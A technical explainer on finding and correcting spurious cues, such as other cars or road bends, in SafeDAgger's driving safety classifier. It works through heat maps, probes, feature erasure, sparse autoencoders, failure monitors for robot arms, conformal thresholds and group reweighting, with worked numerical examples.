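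### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of a camera image by its influence on the classifier's score. One method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. Another works backwards from the score to the pixels.

SafeDAgger's classifier has no camera input of its own, so the backward calculation has to pass through both networks. Write $h = f(x)$ for the features that the driving network computes from the image $x$, and $s = g(h)$ for the classifier's score. The influence of pixel $i$ is then

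$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first factor is how strongly the score depends on feature $j$, and the second is how strongly that feature depends on the pixel. The calculation must start from the safety score, because a map that starts from the steering angle passes through the same features but shows what matters for steering.

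This derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which is not the same as the pixel's contribution to the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. Each unit receives a share of the relevance $R$ from the layer above, in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = R\,\frac{q_i}{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n},$$

where $q_i$ is the unit's value multiplied by its weight. If two features have the values 2 and 1 and the weights 1 and 0.5, they contribute 2 and 0.5, so the first gets 80% of the relevance. Repeating this layer by layer leads back to the pixels.

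Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to current driving networks in *Driving the Wrong Way* and warn that the maps can be misleading. A feature may represent something that has no location in the image, such as lighting or weather, or it may depend on the car's own speed rather than on the image. In one network, the image-processing layers produced strong highlights in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal. In SafeDAgger's single forward view, such an artefact would be easy to mistake for a reaction to the car ahead.

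The classifier gets its input from the driving network's fifth layer. For SafeDAgger, stopping the calculation there and laying the result over the image would be too coarse. The layer sizes that Zhang and Cho list imply that each value in the fifth layer can depend on an area of 110 by 110 pixels, and the whole image is only 160 by 72. A highlight could therefore come from a car, the guard rail beside it or the bend behind it.

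Even a precise map cannot show whether the classifier detects hazards or only other cars and sharp bends. If the classifier raises an alarm and the map highlights a car, the classifier could be a car detector, or it could have correctly judged the car to be too close, since the evidence for the car's distance lies in the same pixels. Comparing the maps for a dangerous car and a harmless one doesn't help much, because both may highlight the car, and the difference in scores is already known from the contrast pairs. The map is more informative when it highlights something unexpected, such as the road surface.

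Heat maps are therefore better at finding new cues than at judging known ones, particularly when a tester pools many maps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, applied this approach to sound. Their design resembles SafeDAgger's, with a small classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network. They trained five such classifiers on clips in which one target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. Then they silenced all but the most influential tenth of each clip, had six audio-language models describe the remaining sound, and kept the descriptions on which at least three models agreed.

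Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on clips without the second sound. For liquid sounds that had always come with female speech, average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The pooled descriptions identified the second sound for three of these four. For the fourth, where birdsong had come with wind, they gave only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had learned dogs together with clocks. It did no worse without the clocks, and no description mentioned them, so it apparently didn't use the shortcut available in its training data.

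The sounds were an easier case than cars. Laughter is not part of applause, so a classifier that depends on laughter to detect applause is clearly relying on a cue. A car can be both the cue and the hazard, so the pooled description "car" would not show whether the classifier detects hazards or only cars. "Patched asphalt" would suggest a cue that the tester could check with contrast pairs that vary the road surface.

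### Probes and what they can read

A probe tests whether a network's features contain a particular property. To test for "car ahead", the tester freezes both networks, records the features $h$ for many frames, and fits

$$P(\text{car ahead}) = \sigma(v \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $v$ and $b$ are the only values to learn. The simulator's records supply the labels. For curvature, the tester fits a weighted sum of the features to the measured curvature of the road. Both probes should learn on some tracks and face their test on others.

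A probe can predict a property that the network doesn't represent, because the probe itself learns. The fifth layer outputs 128 numbers at every position of a coarse grid, so even a linear probe may be able to memorise where cars happened to appear. A control task measures this memorisation. The tester divides the tracks into short stretches, gives each stretch a random label, and trains the same kind of probe to predict that label, testing it on other frames from the same stretches. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising. If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 for real cars and 0.90 for the random labels under the same split, the 0.95 is weak evidence that the network represents cars. If it reaches only 0.55 for the random labels, the result for cars is much more convincing.

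Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this with π0.5, a network that controls robot arms. In the part that produces the arm's movements, their probe recovered facts about the task with a median AUROC of at least 0.997 with training and 0.51, about chance, without it. In the part that processes images and instructions, the figures were 0.998 and 0.87. The untrained part still received the camera image and joint readings, and enough of that information passed through its random weights for the probe to find it. An AUROC of 0.87 for "car ahead" could likewise reflect only the car's presence in the picture.

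If a probe passes both controls, the information is present, but the safety classifier may not use it. This matters especially for SafeDAgger, because its driving network had extra training to detect other cars. A probe that finds cars in the fifth layer mainly confirms that this training worked. It would give the same result whether the safety classifier depended entirely on cars or ignored them.

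A probe on the classifier's last hidden layer is more useful. The classifier's score, the log-odds of "unsafe", is a weighted sum of the values in that layer, so if the best possible linear probe there cannot separate harmless frames with a car from harmless frames without one, the score cannot distinguish them either. A negative result is therefore strong evidence against reliance on cars, provided that the probe had enough frames to learn from. A positive result is ambiguous, because the layer may contain information that does not affect the score.

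The same pair of probes can show why the classifier misses drifts on empty roads. If a probe can read the car's angle to the lane from the fifth layer but not from the classifier's last hidden layer, the classifier receives the information and discards it. If the fifth layer doesn't contain the angle in readable form, training the classifier better won't help, and either the driving network has to change or the classifier needs another input.

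### Erasing the cue

To find out whether the classifier uses the information, the tester can remove it from the features and see whether the score changes. This requires a direction in the feature space that stands for the cue. One way to get it is to take the cue-only pairs, subtract the features of the frame without the car from those of the frame with it, average the differences, and scale the result to length 1. Ordinary driving frames would be a poor basis for this average, since it would then include everything that tends to accompany cars, such as lane changes. Removing the direction $c$ from the features $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

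$$h' = h - (h \cdot c)\,c.$$

In a two-feature example, let the features be $(2, 1)$, the cue direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the score weights $(1, 0.5)$.

- Before the erasure, the score is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, which corresponds to an "unsafe" probability of 0.92.
- The part along the cue direction is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$.
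- The new score is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, a probability of 0.62.

Removing any direction may change the score, so the tester also removes a control direction, the perpendicular $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The features have a component of $-1$ along it, and removing that component leaves $(1.2, 1.6)$. The score is then 2.0, or 0.88 after the sigmoid. Removing the cue direction lowers the score by 2.0, compared with 0.5 for the control.

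This fourfold difference exaggerates how much more sensitive the classifier's weights are to the cue. The frame contained two units of the cue direction but only one of the control direction. Per unit removed, the score changes by 1.0 for the cue and 0.5 for the control, which is only a twofold difference. The other factor of two comes from how much there was to remove. The problem gets worse with thousands of features, because a frame usually contains almost none of a random direction, so removing that direction barely changes the score. A fairer control is a direction whose removal takes away about as much as removing the cue direction does, such as the direction for a harmless property like the colour of the lane markings. The tester should compare the cue with many such controls.

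If the score hardly changes after the erasure, the classifier may still rely on cars. Erasing one direction removes only the information a weighted sum can extract along it, and SafeDAgger's classifier has two hidden layers that can combine features in other ways. Suppose that after the erasure one feature is 0 in frames without a car, +1 when a car is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, with both sides equally common. The feature averages 0 with or without a car, and a linear probe on it has an AUROC of 0.5. But one hidden unit can pass on positive values, and another can pass on negative values with the sign reversed. Their sum is 1 when there is a car and 0 otherwise, so the classifier can still detect every car. A second probe, with the same hidden layers as the safety classifier and trained on the erased features, can test for this. An unchanged score is evidence against reliance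 only if that probe also fails to detect cars.

Erasing a direction at the classifier's last hidden layer avoids this difficulty, since only a weighted sum follows, but it adds little information. If the direction comes from the contrast pairs, erasing it only removes the average difference in log-odds between the two frames of a pair, which the tester has already measured from the outputs.

A large fall in the score is ambiguous too, because the features that represent "car" may also represent "car too close", and erasing one then damages the other. In the two-feature example, let the direction $(1, 0)$ stand for a real hazard. A hazard of size 1 adds 1.0 to the score. Erasing the cue reduces that hazard to $(0.64, -0.48)$, which adds only 0.40, so more than half of the correct warning is lost. The tester should therefore run the erasure on all four combinations of cue and hazard. If scores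 fall for parked cars but stay high for stopped cars in the lane and for drifts, the erased direction mostly represented the cue. If they fall equally for parked and stopped cars, the test shows that the classifier uses information about cars, but not whether it uses that information well.

All this assumes that the tester knows which cue to erase. Zheng and colleagues search for suspicious directions without naming a cue first, by looking for what examples from different classes have in common when a model gives them the same answer. For a safety classifier, these examples would be real hazards and harmless frames that it all flags as unsafe. Their method learns a matrix $A$ with $K$ columns and replaces each frame's features by their projection onto the space that the columns span,

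$$P_A h = A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}h,$$

choosing $A$ so that the projected features alone still produce the answer "unsafe" while staying as close as possible to the originals. Subtracting $P_A h$ from $h$ would erase all $K$ directions together. If $K$ is too small, the space misses some shortcuts, and if it is too large, it takes in irrelevant information. There is a more serious catch for driving. A harmless frame that the classifier flags may have been a near miss, and what it shares with a real hazard could be genuine evidence of danger. Someone still has to look at the frames with the largest projections and decide what they have in common.

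### Sparse features in driving networks

Individual numbers inside a network rarely stand for one thing. A network usually represents more properties than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a dictionary of directions $u_i$ and rebuilds each feature vector $h$ from a few of them:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{minimising } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

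The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the activations $\alpha_i$ to zero. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Training needs no labels, but many of the resulting directions are active in recognisable situations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each direction as a hypothesis that needs a controlled experiment, which is a sensible way to read the driving results too.

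Motzkus and Bernhard found something similar to the twenty-frame remark when they studied GTRS, a network that rates possible paths with separate scores for collisions, progress, traffic-light compliance and other criteria. Several of its sparse features were active when a car was ahead. The researchers replaced each feature in turn with its average value and measured how much each score changed. The "car ahead" features affected every score, including the one for traffic-light compliance. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to treat a car close ahead as evidence about the light, because such a car often means a junction.

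The same features influenced the collision scores much more when the path being considered was likely to hit the car ahead. An internal feature for cars can therefore contribute to both sound and doubtful judgements, so finding one in a safety classifier would not be enough to show that the classifier is faulty. The evidence about traffic lights is incomplete. Motzkus and Bernhard measured the influence on the ten frames that activated each feature most, and kept only the links that were strong relative to the strongest link for the same score. They did not test their explanation directly by building frames with a car ahead and no junction.

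Their example scene also shows the difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses. A feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active because the car could have turned left there, but it counted against the straight path the network chose. In general, the most active features differed considerably from the most influential ones.

They then set three features to zero, chosen because one had a negative influence on several scores and the other two were closely related to it. The network became more cautious: the overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 and the share for staying on the drivable area from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. This is good evidence that the features affect driving. It does not show that these three were special, because the comparison was with leaving the features unaltered, not with removing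 three others. Better driving also does not prove that the three were spurious. Part of the gain makes up for damage from the autoencoder, which lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496 although it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the features. The missing 0.5% evidently mattered, and it could also contain a cue.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, compared presence and use more systematically. They edited camera images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded which sparse features of a single-camera planner changed. Separately, they turned up the same features by hand and measured how much harder the planner braked. If the features that react to a red light are the ones that make the planner brake, the two measurements should agree. The measurements had the same sign in 61% of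 cases, against about 50% by chance, and their correlation was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement positive but moderate, but at this level a feature's reaction to an edited image poorly predicts its effect on the planner's output. Some individual features had a strong and consistent effect on braking. The planner never drove, so all of the results are for paths it planned from recorded images.

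The same planner suggests a kind of cue that was unavailable to SafeDAgger, because it receives a route command and the car's recent motion as well as the image. The researchers ran 9,000 images through it with every combination of three commands and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the sparse features, while the command, the motion and their interaction accounted for 67%. A safety classifier that uses such features could learn to raise an alarm whenever the command is "turn left", and editing cars out of the image would not reveal this.

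### MIND, a monitor built from named features

If sparse features have reliable names, a monitor can use them directly, and its alarms become easier to trace. Ahmed and colleagues built such a monitor, called MIND, for networks that control robot arms. MIND has not been applied to driving, but their study has the most careful checks of those discussed here.

MIND starts from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", with labels from the simulator. A sparse feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true, and the feature is active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature gets the name of the one for which the second percentage is highest. The name must then meet the same thresholds on held-out episodes, where the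 feature must be active in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its activity in any one.

The researchers applied the same rule to shuffled labels, random directions and the network's raw numbers. Shuffled labels never produced a name that held, and on a network called OpenVLA, neither did random directions or raw numbers. The sparse features had a smaller advantage on another network, LingBot-VLA. In a pot-lifting task, they covered 37 to 39 of 74 concepts, compared with up to 29 for the raw numbers and 14 for random directions.

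Under the rule's 5% minimum, a feature named "car ahead" could be inactive for most cars, so erasing it might leave the classifier's reliance on cars almost unchanged. And if every car in the naming data came with a hazard, "car ahead" and "hazard" would fit a feature equally well, so the naming data, like the behavioural test, would need frames that separate cars from hazards.

A feature's name describes only when the feature is active. To test whether features also affect the robot's movement, Ahmed and colleagues clamped individual features, holding each at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot moved. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while clamping other features or random directions never raised it by more than 0.08.

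On π0.5 the clamp had the opposite effect. Holding the feature for movement in one direction at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. The feature's name was accurate, since it was active just before such movements, but raising it drove the arm the other way. The same was true of ordinary probes that the researchers trained with labels, where every direction that predicted the movement pointed slightly against the direction that caused it. The direction from which a probe reads a car may therefore differ from the one through which a car affects the safety score. This is another reason not to treat a probe's success, or a failed erasure along its direction, as conclusive.

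For failure detection, MIND computes a score from how long each named feature has recently been active and how often it switches on and off. In simulation with π0.5, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor that used all the internal features in their original, dense form. The intervals overlap almost completely, so neither was clearly better. MIND raised false alarms in about three of 88 successful episodes (3%), against about five (6%) for the dense monitor, a difference of only about two episodes. More usefully, restricting the monitor to named features did not reduce its accuracy.

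In its linear version, the score splits exactly into one contribution per concept:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j),$$

where $z_j$ is a recorded number, $w_j$ its weight, and the bars mark averages over successful episodes. A driving monitor of this form would show directly how much of an alarm came from "car ahead" and how much from "drifting out of lane". The monitor behind the 0.991 used a tree-based model, however, to which this formula does not apply.

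The results were much weaker on a physical robot. In 19 attempts to place a pot and its lid on a stove, MIND's main version reached an AUROC of 0.70 and the dense monitor 0.74. In 22 attempts to stack cups, they reached 0.60 and 0.61. All four intervals include 0.5, which is chance. The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes, but choosing the best of several on so few attempts inflates the result. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to the recordings. An operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure. Recordings of real driving also contain little footage of failures.

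The explanations were less reliable than the alarms, even in simulation. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of named features, and it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. On the physical stove task, it was right in three of the eight failures that could be checked. It often confused failing to grasp the lid with grasping it but failing to place it, because the features named for holding the lid were briefly active even when the hand was empty.

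## Correcting a classifier that relies on the cue

When a classifier raises alarms at harmless cars or misses drifts on empty roads, the fault may lie in its labels, its data or its training, and fixing one may not fix the others. The label audit and the probes narrow down what to fix.

| What the tests found | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop simulation contradicts many of the labels | Change the label |
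| A combination of cue and hazard has no frames, or frames from only a few incidents | Collect or build more |
| Every combination has enough frames, and a probe can read the hazard from the driving network's features, but the classifier still gets it wrong | Reweight the groups or retrain the classifier's last layers |
| A probe cannot read the hazard from those features | Give the classifier another input |

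The label comes first, because all the other remedies train on it.

### Counting braking in the label

SafeDAgger's label ignores braking, although the driving network already makes a yes-or-no decision to brake. Write $b$ for that decision and $b^*$ for the reference driver's, with 1 for braking and 0 for not braking. A better rule labels a frame "unsafe" if

$$(u - u^*)^2 > \tau \quad \text{or} \quad (b^* = 1 \text{ and } b = 0).$$

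The frame just before the network hits a stopped car then counts as "unsafe", as it should.

The extra condition makes the label more accurate but also ties it more closely to cars. In Zhang's rule, the reference driver slows down only when a car ahead is close and neither neighbouring lane is free. Every frame that changes from "safe" to "unsafe" therefore contains another car, and a car detector matches the label more often than before. Braking also has the same timing problem as lane changes. A network that brakes a third of a second late produces ten "unsafe" frames, even with plenty of room left.

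Labels from closed-loop simulation avoid both problems but take more computation. Ten two-second runs from each of 10,000 frames add up to 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, of simulated driving. Relabelling can start with the frames where the deviation label is most likely to be wrong, which are those where the steering difference is small but the car is close behind another, and those where the steering difference is large but the car is far from any obstacle.

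### Collecting the missing frames

SafeDAgger's procedure will not fill a gap in the data, because it adds only the frames that the classifier flags. If the classifier misses a drift on an empty road, those frames never enter the training set, and the next classifier cannot learn from them. The tester has to add such frames separately, either by creating drifts in the simulator, as for the separating frames, or by also saving and labeling a random share of the frames rated "safe".

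Harmless cars are easier to add. The tester parks cars beside the training tracks, lets the driving network drive again and labels the new frames by what happens. The tester can also delete cars that don't affect the drive, as Roelofs and colleagues did in their tests, to produce matching frames without the cue.

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure classifier for robot arms that is much like SafeDAgger's safety classifier. At every step, it computes a failure score from the last-layer features of a frozen network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Training requires only a success or failure label for each run, not the time at which the run went wrong. On tasks absent from training, the better of two designs reached an average AUROC of 0.78 in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a physical arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on such tasks.

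In LIBERO, one of the simulated benchmarks, successful runs ended as soon as the arm completed its task, while failed runs continued to the time limit. A classifier could therefore have separated them perfectly by counting elapsed time. The researchers removed this shortcut from the evaluation by scoring all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

### How a conformal threshold works

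The alarm in *SAFE* depends on a conformal threshold, which is set from successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate $\alpha$. A simple version works as follows:

1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the classifier, and divide them into two sets.
2. Use one set to compute the average failure score $\mu_t$ at each time step $t$.
3. For each of the $n$ runs in the other set, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds $\mu_t$.
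4. Sort these $n$ amounts from smallest to largest, and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm in a new run whenever its score exceeds $\mu_t + q$.

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ is the 95th smallest amount. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its largest excess is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds $q$ is at most 5%. *SAFE* uses a refined version in which the margin above the average also varies over time.

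The calculation depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and runs on new tasks may not. *SAFE* calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unfamiliar ones, and the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen level on three of five benchmarks.

Even when the assumption holds, the threshold limits only the overall rate of false alarms, not misses, and it does not stop the classifier from relying on a cue. If drives past parked cars make up 4% of the successful runs, a classifier could raise an alarm in every one of them and still meet a 5% limit. The method also needs a small change for driving. An average score at step 200 makes sense for robot tasks because they have a beginning and an end, but open-ended driving does not. The tester could instead compare the highest score in each stretch of road with one constant threshold.

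### Adding perturbed runs

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs under altered conditions to this classifier's training data. They placed extra objects in the scene without blocking the arm's usual path, reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, or did both. They then reran the frozen robot network under each new condition and labelled the new run by whether it succeeded, because the arm may move differently and fail where it previously succeeded. They rejected simulated runs in which the arm's path was almost the same as one already in the training set.

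They added the perturbed runs to the classifier's training data, to the calibration data, or to both. The table shows the results of adding them to both, for three robot networks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures that trigger an alarm into one number that is high only when both shares are high.

| Robot network | ROC-AUC without perturbed runs | ROC-AUC with them | F1 without | F1 with | F1 of always predicting failure |
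|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Several of these ROC-AUC values are below 0.5, probably because of how the area was computed rather than because the classifiers rank failures worse than chance. Rajaprakash and colleagues varied $\alpha$, recorded the rates of correct and false alarms at each setting, and computed the area under the resulting curve. The area apparently covers only the false alarm rates that these settings reached. A rule that always predicts failure gets 0 in their results, where the standard measure would give 0.5, and their appendix shows the area growing from 0 as $\alpha$ increases. If a good classifier catches 90% of failures at every setting but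 its false alarm rate never exceeds 40%, its area is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, which is lower than the 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random and covers the whole range.

So the measure depends on both how well the classifier ranks runs and the range its thresholds cover. For π0 in simulation, adding perturbed runs only to the calibration data raised the value from 0.33 to 0.44, almost the whole gain, although the classifier and its scores had not changed. *SAFE*'s version of AUROC, which uses each run's highest score, would have stayed the same.

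The gain for OpenVLA, from 0.59 to 0.80, is the largest in the table and the least certain. Its p-value was 0.026, but correcting for twelve comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.004. The other three gains meet that threshold. The F1 results are easier to interpret and less encouraging. OpenVLA's F1 hardly changed and was only slightly above the score for always predicting failure, which is high because OpenVLA failed in 71% of the test runs. For π0 on the physical arm, always predicting failure scored higher than both versions of the classifier.

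More variety did not reliably help Rajaprakash and colleagues, who generally got worse results from runs with changed lighting, different table surfaces and unusual sentence forms than from runs with extra objects and simple rewording. Their results give some support for training and calibrating on perturbed runs when conditions will change. But the team did not test whether the original classifier relied on any particular cue, so the results don't show that such runs correct reliance on a spurious one. To show that, a driving study would have to measure how a harmless car affects the classifier's output before and after adding the new runs.

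### Reweighting the groups

If the label is sound and every combination has enough frames, reweighting the existing data may be enough. Suppose that in the 10,000 invented frames from the label audit, the cue is a car and "unsafe" now means a real hazard. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all frames, where a frame's loss is $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct answer. Hazards without a car make up only 4% of the frames, so the classifier can get most of them wrong without raising the average loss much.

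Group reweighting gives each of the four groups the same total influence. With $N$ frames in all and $n_g$ in group $g$, each frame in that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{4\,n_g}.$$

| Group | Frames | Weight per frame | Loss before a change | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, hazard | 1,800 | 1.39 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Car, no hazard | 1,200 | 2.08 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| No car, hazard | 400 | 6.25 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
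| No car, no hazard | 6,600 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With these weights, a car detector's accuracy falls from 84% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The last two columns show how this affects training. They give a classifier's losses before and after a hypothetical small change that reduces its heavy reliance on cars. Before the change, the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of about 90% where the loss is 0.1, but only 14% for hazards without a car. The change raises the ordinary average loss from 0.31 to 0.41, so ordinary training would move the classifier in the opposite direction. It lowers the reweighted average from 0.85 to 0.68, so reweighted training would move the classifier towards the change.

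### Training on the worst group

Worst-group training, known as Group DRO, adjusts the weights as it goes along, giving more weight to whichever groups the classifier currently handles worst:

1. Give each of the four groups a weight of 0.25.
2. Compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
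4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

With $\eta = 0.5$ and the losses before the change, the multipliers are 1.05, 1.82, 2.72 and 1.05, in the order of the table. After rescaling, the weights are 0.16, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.16. If the classifier then changes as in the last column, the weights after the next round are 0.12, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.12. The third group then has nearly half of the total weight, though it contains only 4% of the frames. Unlike fixed reweighting, this method does not keep giving extra weight to a group that is rare but easy.

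Weighting rare frames heavily can make a classifier memorise them. If the 400 hazard frames without another car come from only a few incidents, the classifier can reduce its loss on them by learning what one corner looks like, without learning to detect a drift anywhere else. Adding new incidents reduces this risk, but repeating or upweighting the same ones does not.

Final-layer retraining reduces this danger by changing fewer values. The tester draws 400 frames from each group, freezes everything except the classifier's output layer, and refits that layer on these 1,600 frames. This can work only if the classifier's last hidden layer still contains information about the hazard. If a probe detects the hazard from the driving network's features but not from that hidden layer, the tester has to retrain the whole classifier. SafeDAgger's classifier is small enough that this takes little compute,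 and the driving network can stay frozen.

### Which correction methods work with little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared Group DRO and final-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. The tasks were image classification, not driving, but the conditions were realistic for a safety classifier. Training data were scarce, the cue almost always accompanied the class, and the validation data used to choose the settings had the same imbalance.

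One explanation-based method removes the cue's direction from the model's features, much like the erasure test for a safety classifier. Another keeps the features but adds a training penalty when the output is sensitive to that direction. A third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), alters images just enough to flip the model's answer, then adds them to the training data to break the link between cue and class.

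The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. But Bender was also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to a model that was already biased, which made the comparison uniform, but Group DRO is usually used from the start of training. They cite earlier comparisons with mixed results, including some in which ordinary training matched or beat the correction methods.

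For driving, the practical findings matter more than the ranking. Every method except CFKD required labels showing which frames contained the cue. When people cannot label the frames by hand, a program called SpRAy can produce heat maps for many images and group similar maps, so that a person can label whole groups. It worked poorly on complex cues and very rare combinations. A simulator avoids much of the labeling problem because its records show where the cars and bends are, but the hazard labels still require closed-loop runs.

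The validation data also had too few frames of the rare combinations to choose settings reliably. In a validation set of 500 frames with the proportions of the invented example, only 20 would show a hazard without a car. If one setting gets 12 of them right and another gets 14, they differ by two frames, which may come from the same incident. The tester should therefore build extra validation frames for the rare groups before tuning.

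For a simulated driving network, contrast pairs are a close equivalent of CFKD's altered images, and their labels can come from closed-loop runs. Adding these pairs to the training data is a sensible first attempt, though Delzer and Bender did not test it on driving.

### Giving the classifier other inputs

Reweighting can't supply information that the features lack, such as closing speed in SafeDAgger. To estimate closing speed, the classifier needs a second image or a direct measurement of distance and speed.

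Bends provide a well-documented example of a monitor that lacked the right input. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1.5, a driving network that writes a short explanation, such as "keep lane", and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The paper's monitor checks whether the planned path carries out the manoeuvre in the explanation, and does not predict hazards. A language model scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. One version instead uses a model that only chooses among fixed answers.

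In the basic version, the scoring model received the path as a list of positions measured from the car's initial heading, which made a bend look like a sideways manoeuvre. In one case, the explanation was to nudge left around a trash bin, but the road curved right and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading, so the monitor raised an alarm. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the explanation.

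Yu and colleagues then added the path's distance from the lane centre, which they computed from a detailed map. They tested both versions on 100 plans whose explanations human annotators had judged reliable. In 26 of these plans, the explanation did not match the path. F1 rose with all four scoring models, from a range of 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. With the strongest scoring model, false alarms fell from 15 to 4, while correct alarms rose from 18 to 21. The smallest scoring model did better with lane information than the strongest did without it (0.71 against 0.61). The new version also had adapted instructions and examples, so the lane information may not account for the whole gain.

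Better handling of bends clearly improved the consistency check, but the tests included too few unsafe paths to show a reliable improvement in detecting danger. Only 9 of the 100 paths were unsafe, and 7 of those did not match their explanations. The version with lane information flagged all 7 with every scoring model, while the basic version flagged 5 or 6 of the 9 unsafe paths. The version with lane information also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from more hazardous scenes, it flagged 7 to 10 and the basic version flagged 7 to 9, which is not a clear difference.

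Some errors remained because the monitor still had no information about other vehicles. It could not measure the gap to the car ahead, so two of the scoring models sometimes treated mild acceleration as a failure to "keep distance". A safety classifier may likewise need separate inputs for bends and for traffic, and adding one will not correct errors caused by the lack of the other.

### Using the cue in proportion

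A correction can remove information the classifier needs. A car stopped in the lane is both the cue and the hazard, so a classifier with no information about cars cannot detect it. Erasing the cue's direction from the features can also weaken correct warnings, as in the erasure test. Delzer and Bender note that erasure avoids this only if the cue and the genuine signal lie in nearly independent directions.

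The presence of a car can be some evidence of a hazard. In the invented data, the odds of a hazard are 400 to 6,600 without a car and 1,800 to 1,200 with one, about 25 times as high. On a road lined with parked cars, a car might only double the odds. If the rest of the evidence is independent of the car, a classifier that outputs log-odds should then add $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, when a car is present. A classifier trained on the original data learns to add $\ln 25$, or about 3.2, which produces needless alarms, while one trained on balanced groups learns to add nothing.

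A classifier that gives no weight to the presence of another car can miss hazards. Suppose the alarm threshold is a 10% probability of a hazard, and the other evidence in a frame puts the odds at 1 to 12, or about 8%. If a car in the frame doubles the odds to 1 to 6, or about 14%, that is enough for an alarm. A classifier that ignores the car stays at 8% and raises no alarm, even if there is a hazard.

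One solution is to train on balanced groups, then add back to the score an amount based on how often hazards occur with and without cars in ordinary driving. These frequencies should come from roads like those where the car will drive. The pass mark for harmless cars should also allow their presence to have a small effect on the score. Distance and closing speed are still better evidence than the presence of a car, so a classifier that has them needs to rely less on presence alone.

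### Retesting on new kinds of frames

The separating frames used to correct the classifier can't also be used to test the correction. A classifier trained on frames of cars parked on the right shoulder may have learned that those cars are harmless but nothing about a lorry in the next lane. Testing it on a random tenth of the same frames, held back from training, would not reveal this, because they would show the same kind of scene.

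The tester should reserve whole kinds of scenes for the retest before starting the correction. If parked cars and drifts to the right go into training, the retest can use oncoming cars on a divided road, parked lorries, and drifts to the left, all on tracks absent from training. Rajaprakash and colleagues partly did this in their physical trials, which included changed lighting and altered starting positions of the arm. Neither change was among the perturbations listed for training on that arm.

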